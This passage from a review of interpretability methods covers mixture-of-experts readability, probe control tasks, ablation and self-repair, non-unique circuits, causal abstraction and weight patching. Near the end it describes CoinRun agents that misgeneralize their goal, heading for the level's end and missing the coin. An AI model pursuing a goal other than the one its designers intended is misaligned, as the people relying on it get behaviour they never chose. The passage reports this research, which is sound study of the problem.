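MoE-X predicted ordinary text slightly worse than a model with ordinary experts at the small size, but slightly better at the medium size. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 19.4 compared with 18.4 for the small versions, and 14.8 compared with 15.4 for the medium versions.

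In an ordinary mixture of experts, every chosen expert adds to the same list of numbers, the hidden state, so two experts with different jobs can overwrite each other's output. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) presents a design, MoWE, in which each expert reads the whole hidden state but writes to only one of its 768 coordinates, and no two experts share a coordinate.

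A language model described each coordinate from 20 passages where it was most active, then judged how well the description fitted 20 new passages. Vague descriptions fit almost anything, so the team also judged descriptions borrowed from other coordinates. If r is the score with the right description and q the score with a borrowed one, then

specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q).

Another control was to rotate the coordinates at random. This keeps all the information but changes the axes, so if specificity stays the same, the original axes were no more specific than random ones.

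| Model | Right description | Borrowed description | Specificity | Specificity after rotation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 2.452 |
| Ordinary experts | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 0.289 | 2.220 |
| MoWE | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 0.384 | 2.417 |

Ordinary experts ranked last when the test included the borrowed descriptions, and their coordinates were no more readable than random directions. They would have ranked first without those descriptions. This doesn't contradict Herbst and colleagues, who probed neurons inside the experts, whereas this test examined the experts' outputs. An expert can have readable neurons and still add its output to the same coordinates as the other experts.

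A smaller experiment, with data from 32 hidden causes, shows the same distinction. Both kinds of router learned to choose experts by cause to about the same degree, but only MoWE kept the causes largely separate in its output.

MoWE predicted text slightly better than the dense model, with almost the same computation per token and 97.7% of the speed. Its perplexity was about 22% higher than that of the ordinary mixture of experts, though that model had a third more parameters. The readability scores come from one trained model of each kind, so the test needs repeating.

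MoWE's coordinates were also easier to use for steering. Mankash and colleagues recorded seven values from one example of a refusal, then added them while the model processed 100 dangerous requests. MoWE's next word began a refusal every time, while the same procedure produced no new refusals in the dense model. The researchers didn't check the rest of the replies.

### Is the neuron the right unit?

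An expert may not have a single function even if its neurons are easy to interpret, since Lasy and colleagues found that tokens are routed to an expert for many unrelated reasons. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that a better unit to interpret than the expert is a token's path, the sequence of top-ranked experts it visits in successive layers. In gpt-oss-20b, the English word "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning followed the same path through nine layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon took different paths depending on whether it appeared in Python code, in a time of day, or before a list or explanation.

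With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so tokens that share one must have been similar at every step. Matching this strict could make groups from a dense model look coherent too. When Ye and colleagues grouped tokens by the part of the hidden state that can't affect routing, at least 95% of the groups were interpretable, but they mostly contained repeats of one token. Groups based on the part that does affect routing averaged 4.3 different tokens out of 10. Routing paths may therefore reveal shared function better, but showing that mixture-of-experts models have an advantage would require a comparison with a dense model.

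### Building a transparent agent or explaining an opaque one

Even if MoWE is easier to read than a dense model, its coordinates don't explain the dense model. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, warns researchers not to confuse building a transparent replacement for an opaque agent with explaining the opaque agent. They should judge the replacement by how well it performs and the explanation by its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the opaque agent does.

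Imitating a network accurately can conflict with performing well. Suppose the warehouse robot crashes at one blind corner, and researchers train a simple set of rules to imitate its network. Rules that avoid the crash make a better robot but a worse explanation, because they leave out the network's fault. A more accurate imitation can also perform worse. Bewley describes decision trees that imitated car-driving agents. The largest trees copied more than 99.9% of unseen decisions correctly, yet medium-sized ones were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

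Fidelity also depends on the situations in which researchers measure it. A small mistake can take the imitation into situations that the original agent never reaches, and later mistakes can take it further away. Researchers may therefore learn little about the original from a score based on the imitation's own runs.

| | Building a system with visible parts | Explaining a finished network |
|---|---|---|
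| Starting unit | A module, level or reward that the designer chose | A neuron, weight or direction that researchers propose or search for |
| Required labels | None for ordinary experts, but separate rewards or labelled intermediate steps for modules with set jobs | Task labels for most probes and masks, but none for parameter decomposition |
| Available interventions | Disable, replace or retrain a module, or change its reward | Remove, patch or edit a part after finding it |
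| Cost to performance | From none to a substantial loss, depending on the constraint | None if the network stays unchanged |
| Typical false conclusion | A module does the job that its name or inputs suggest | The network uses whatever a probe can read |

How much performance a system loses by having visible parts depends on the comparison. Locality penalties made small game-playing agents win less often. Some puzzle models with a single state matched a two-level model, so the two levels brought no clear gain in performance to offset their drawbacks.

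Explaining a trained network can also worsen its performance if the explanation becomes part of the system. When Yang and colleagues passed GPT-2's activations through a sparse autoencoder, the model's perplexity rose from 22.8 to 31.6. An autoencoder used only for analysis doesn't affect performance, and it can close much of the interpretability gap between dense and modular models. In the MoWE study, applying one to the dense model raised specificity from 0.375 to 0.489, which was not clearly different from the 0.523 that MoWE achieved without an autoencoder.

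## What can a task partition show about what a system has learned?

Researchers usually use a list of parts and their tasks to draw a larger conclusion, such as which part is responsible for a task or what goal an agent has. These conclusions go beyond the measurements, so they can be wrong even when the measurements are right.

### From readable information to information in use

A probe can score well either because the network represents a property or because the probe has learned the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to tell these cases apart. They gave every English word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognising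 each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

These are the results for three probes on ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

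The probe with 1,000 units is the most accurate by 0.1 points, but it can memorise almost any labels, so its accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

Selectivity also depends on the network. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, probably because individual words are easier to recognise in the first. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes only from the probe. The paper's own method was the least selective of those it compared, but its other tests suggested the opposite.

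A good control can use the same shortcuts as the probe it is compared with. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a language model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

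Even a very selective probe can't show that the network uses the information it decodes. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, deleting the probes' directions did about as much damage as deleting random ones, so those probes gave no evidence that the network used what they decoded.

The random directions also have to carry about as much variance as the probe's direction. If activations have 500 dimensions and a total variance of 100, a random direction has a variance of 0.2 on average. The probe's direction might have a variance of 10, and deleting it could do more harm than deleting a random one, regardless of what it represents.

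Researchers can also edit a direction and check whether the output changes as predicted. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how a successful edit can mislead. Suppose a language model stores the subject's gender as g (−1 for "man", +1 for "woman") but never uses it to choose verbs. Another number, n, makes the next verb singular (−1) or plural (+1). A researcher looking for a rule that gives women plural verbs could describe the state with the coordinates

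(g, n − g).

A sentence about one man has gender g = −1 and number n = −1, which gives it the coordinates (−1, 0). Replacing its first coordinate with the one from a sentence about a woman gives (1, 0). This converts back to g = 1 and n = 1, so the verb becomes plural as well. The link between gender and the verb comes from the researcher's choice of coordinates rather than from the model.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found one for this false rule in Pythia-1B, a real language model, and a more plausible one in Llama 3.1 8B. The second seemed to hold the carried 1 in sums such as 27 + 64, and editing it could change the answer by 10. But deleting its two dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% on average. Backup components may have hidden some of the damage, but the model probably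 carries the 1 in another way.

### From damage to responsibility

Suppose the warehouse robot has two modules that can both read barcodes, and it needs only one of them.

| Removed | Barcodes read correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% |
| Module A | 96% |
| Module B | 96% |
| Both modules | 4% |

Averaging over the two orders of removal is one way to split the credit for the 92 points. Removing a module first lowers accuracy by 0 points and removing it second lowers it by 92, so each module gets 46. But each would also get 46 if the modules read different barcodes and removing either module lowered accuracy to 50%. A single score per module therefore can't distinguish two copies of a skill from a division of labour.

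Testing combinations of modules distinguishes them, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A layer with 32 experts has 496 pairs and more than 4 billion combinations of any size.

The table also does not show whether module B normally reads barcodes or starts only when A is missing. Recording B's output before and after removing A would show which. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made this kind of comparison in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using factual prompts such as which sport a named player plays. They measured how much each layer directly added to the score of the model's preferred next word, and how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

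Ablating a layer should lower the word's score by at least the layer's direct contribution, since later layers also lose the information it supplied. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. Some later layers that normally lowered the word's score also lowered it less. If a layer adds 3 points and other layers make up 2 when it is ablated, the score falls by only 1.

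Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units and so encourages spare capacity, cannot explain this, because the developers trained the model without it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that many attention heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B also undergo self-repair, though the repair is imperfect. A small ablation effect in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the ablated part is unimportant.

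A large effect can also be misleading, because zeroing a part can do damage just by putting the network in an unnatural state. Patching reduces this problem, but the copied value can still conflict with activity in the rest of the network. For example, one neuron in the robot's network might indicate that the gripper is holding a parcel while the rest of the network indicates that it is empty.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) connects this problem to dormant subspaces, along which the network's internal state doesn't vary across ordinary inputs. Any edit that moves the state along one of them therefore makes it unnatural. The paper proposes a training method that limits such deviations along the directions that affect the behaviour.

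### Can several partitions be right?

Even if every test of a partition succeeds, another partition might pass the same tests. Suppose a lamp should light when exactly one of two sensors, a and b, is on. A small network has four hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b),  h₂ = ReLU(b − a),  h₃ = ReLU(a + b),  h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1).

It adds them as

y = ½(h₁ + h₂ + h₃) − h₄

and lights the lamp if y is above 0.25.

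| Sensors on | Whole network | Only h₁ and h₂ | Only h₃ and h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each pair of neurons solves the task by itself. The first pair detects a difference between the sensors, while the second counts the sensors that are on and cancels the result if both are. A search that stopped at the first working circuit could find either method, but the whole network uses both. The second pair can also be interpreted in more than one way, because h₃ could represent "at least one sensor is on" or how many are on.

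Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on the same task, XOR. They found 85 circuits that got every answer right on their own. Each circuit averaged about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to locate them in the network.

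Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. XOR has only four basic inputs, so a wrong explanation can easily fit by chance. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations. But the team still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network trained on a richer task, distinguishing handwritten 0s from 1s.

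Language models can also contain different circuits that perform the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Anna gave a drink to". They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each scored 100% with the rest of the model switched off.

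Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation, but another of their results makes this less certain. When they deleted the first circuit and kept the rest of the network, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though nearly all of the second circuit was still there. The second circuit works in isolation but apparently not alongside the remaining connections, so the search may have partly created a mechanism that the intact network doesn't use.

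Circuits can also look specialised without doing different jobs. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models. Each circuit copies a token from earlier in a sequence. The circuits differed depending on whether the tokens were common or rare. But connections found only in circuits for one frequency range also helped copy tokens from the others, and in the four larger models a core shared by the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. The tests could detect real specialisation, because they found it in six small models that used separate components for two rules.

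Some differences between circuits are real in large models too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which a circuit from one version of a task reproduced only 39% of the model's performance on another version, while that version's own circuit reproduced 93%. Researchers therefore need to test each circuit on the other's task before drawing conclusions from their differences.

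How much two tasks appear to overlap also depends on the size of the units compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that one method selected identical circuits for Boolean logic and name completion in Gemma 2 models when the units were whole components. When the units were neurons, the overlap between different tasks was at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two tasks can therefore use the same components but mostly different neurons within them.

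### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

Researchers can start with an algorithm and look for its variables in the network, instead of looking for a circuit first. Suppose a network sees two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no otherwise. One algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. To test whether the network uses it, researchers replace the part of the network's state that supposedly holds the first result with the same part from another input. The network's answer should change whenever the algorithm predicts it will.

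The part may not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers first train a map that converts the state into new coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm for a task will pass this test on any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different states, that every layer can reach at least one state leading to each possible answer, and that the algorithm fits within the network's layers.

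Because every input has its own state, the map can work like a codebook, giving each state whatever values the algorithm needs. When an exchange creates a new combination of values, the map can convert it into some state that leads to the predicted answer. The map then supplies the algorithm, so the exchange can produce the predicted answer even if the network does not use that algorithm.

This also happened in experiments with language models that had to complete sentences with the right name. A flexible map achieved near-perfect results even when the models' weights were random, and it also worked on small trained models that couldn't do the task. A linear map did much worse on untrained models, and its results improved roughly in step with the largest model's ability.

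One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. But a linear map can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, and it can also create false connections, as the gender example shows.

Testing on new kinds of input is a stronger safeguard. The flexible map failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that a good explanation should predict what a system will do in new situations. If a system really has a variable for "these two objects match", the variable should also work for objects that researchers didn't use to find it. Such tests can expose a codebook, but they can't distinguish between two explanations that both hold for the new inputs.

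Researchers could also prefer the shortest explanation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives this some support, citing evidence that people and neural networks both tend to learn solutions with short descriptions. But Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. Finding the smallest circuit is also computationally intractable, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

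Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation must be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could similarly accept several explanations. This is reasonable when choosing a repair that works under all of them, but not when claiming which method the network uses.

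### Where an effect appears and where a skill is stored

Suppose training teaches the warehouse robot to slow down near people. Module 1 gets new weights that detect people, and module 2 passes the warning to the wheels, as it already did for other warnings. Copying module 2's activation from the trained robot into an untrained one makes the untrained robot slow down, because the activation contains the warning. Copying module 1's weights also works, but copying only module 2's weights has no effect, because the untrained module 1 still sends no warning.

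Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, used this idea to study how language models follow instructions. They compared base models with versions that had further training to follow instructions, and gave both the same input. They found a direction in the trained model's activations that was associated with following an instruction, then measured how closely a model's state matched it. If F is that match, the score for copying one component's weights into the base model is

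(F with the copied weights − F in the base model) / (F in the trained model − F in the base model).

A score of 0 means no recovery, and 1 means full recovery. They also copied activations and scored them the same way.

When the instruction was to answer in capital letters, copying activations mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights mainly identified neurons in early layers. Removing a few of those heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it, and restoring the early neurons recovered much more. This suggests that the early neurons help create the signal and the heads pass it on.

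Tracing back from the 20 most important heads led to some of the same neurons found by copying weights. In the smallest model, the overlap averaged 0.35 per head across six kinds of instruction. This partly supports the proposed route.

The method locates only what the further training changed, so "stored" has a narrow meaning here. In the robot example, module 2 would score 0 even though the robot can't slow down without it. A skill that both models already had would not show up. The method also needs two models with the same architecture. The team could reliably study only six kinds of instruction because the directions for the others were too weak.

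Testing every neuron is also slow. It took about 20 days for a model with 13 billion parameters. A faster estimate took 28 seconds but found only 49% of the 1,000 neurons that the full test ranked highest.

### From subtasks to goals

Knowing how an agent performs its subtasks doesn't reveal what it will pursue in a new situation. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents could still run and jump well, but they often missed it and went to the end of the level.

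Agents trained with more varied coin positions were more likely to pursue the coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the training levels was enough for an agent to find them anywhere in new levels. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another agent that learned to pursue the coin through further training on levels with moved coins, without being told its reward on those levels.

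On the original levels, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end require the same moves. A partition into running, jumping and avoiding monsters could describe agents with either goal, and removing the jumping part should harm both kinds of agent. These studies didn't compare the agents' internal parts, so the agents may have differed in other ways. But an ablation on the original levels that measured only success at those subtasks wouldn't indicate which goal an agent had.

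Researchers need levels on which the two goals conflict. They could also edit the agent's representation of the coin's position, if it has one, and check whether the agent changes course. In Sokoban, edits of this kind changed the agent's route, but the experiments didn't test which goal it would follow if its usual goal conflicted with another.

### The strongest claim for each kind of evidence

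| Evidence | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| A selective probe works on new inputs | The part carries the information in an easily readable form |
| Deleting a direction does more harm than deleting comparable random ones | The task depends on something along that direction |
| Editing a direction changes the output as predicted | The direction can control the output, though the network may not normally use it that way |
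| Removing a part ruins a task | The rest of the network can't do the task in the state that the removal creates |
| Removing a part does no harm | The task doesn't need that part while the others are intact |
| Removing two parts gives a double dissociation | The tasks depend on the parts to different degrees, though both parts may perform the same operation |
| A circuit performs a task alone | The circuit is one sufficient way to do the task |
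| An algorithm predicts the effect of exchanges on new kinds of input | The algorithm describes the network well over that range of inputs |
| Copied weights restore a skill | The training changes in those weights are enough to recover that much of the skill in that base model |
| An agent pursues one goal when two conflict | The agent favours that goal over the tested alternative in similar situations |
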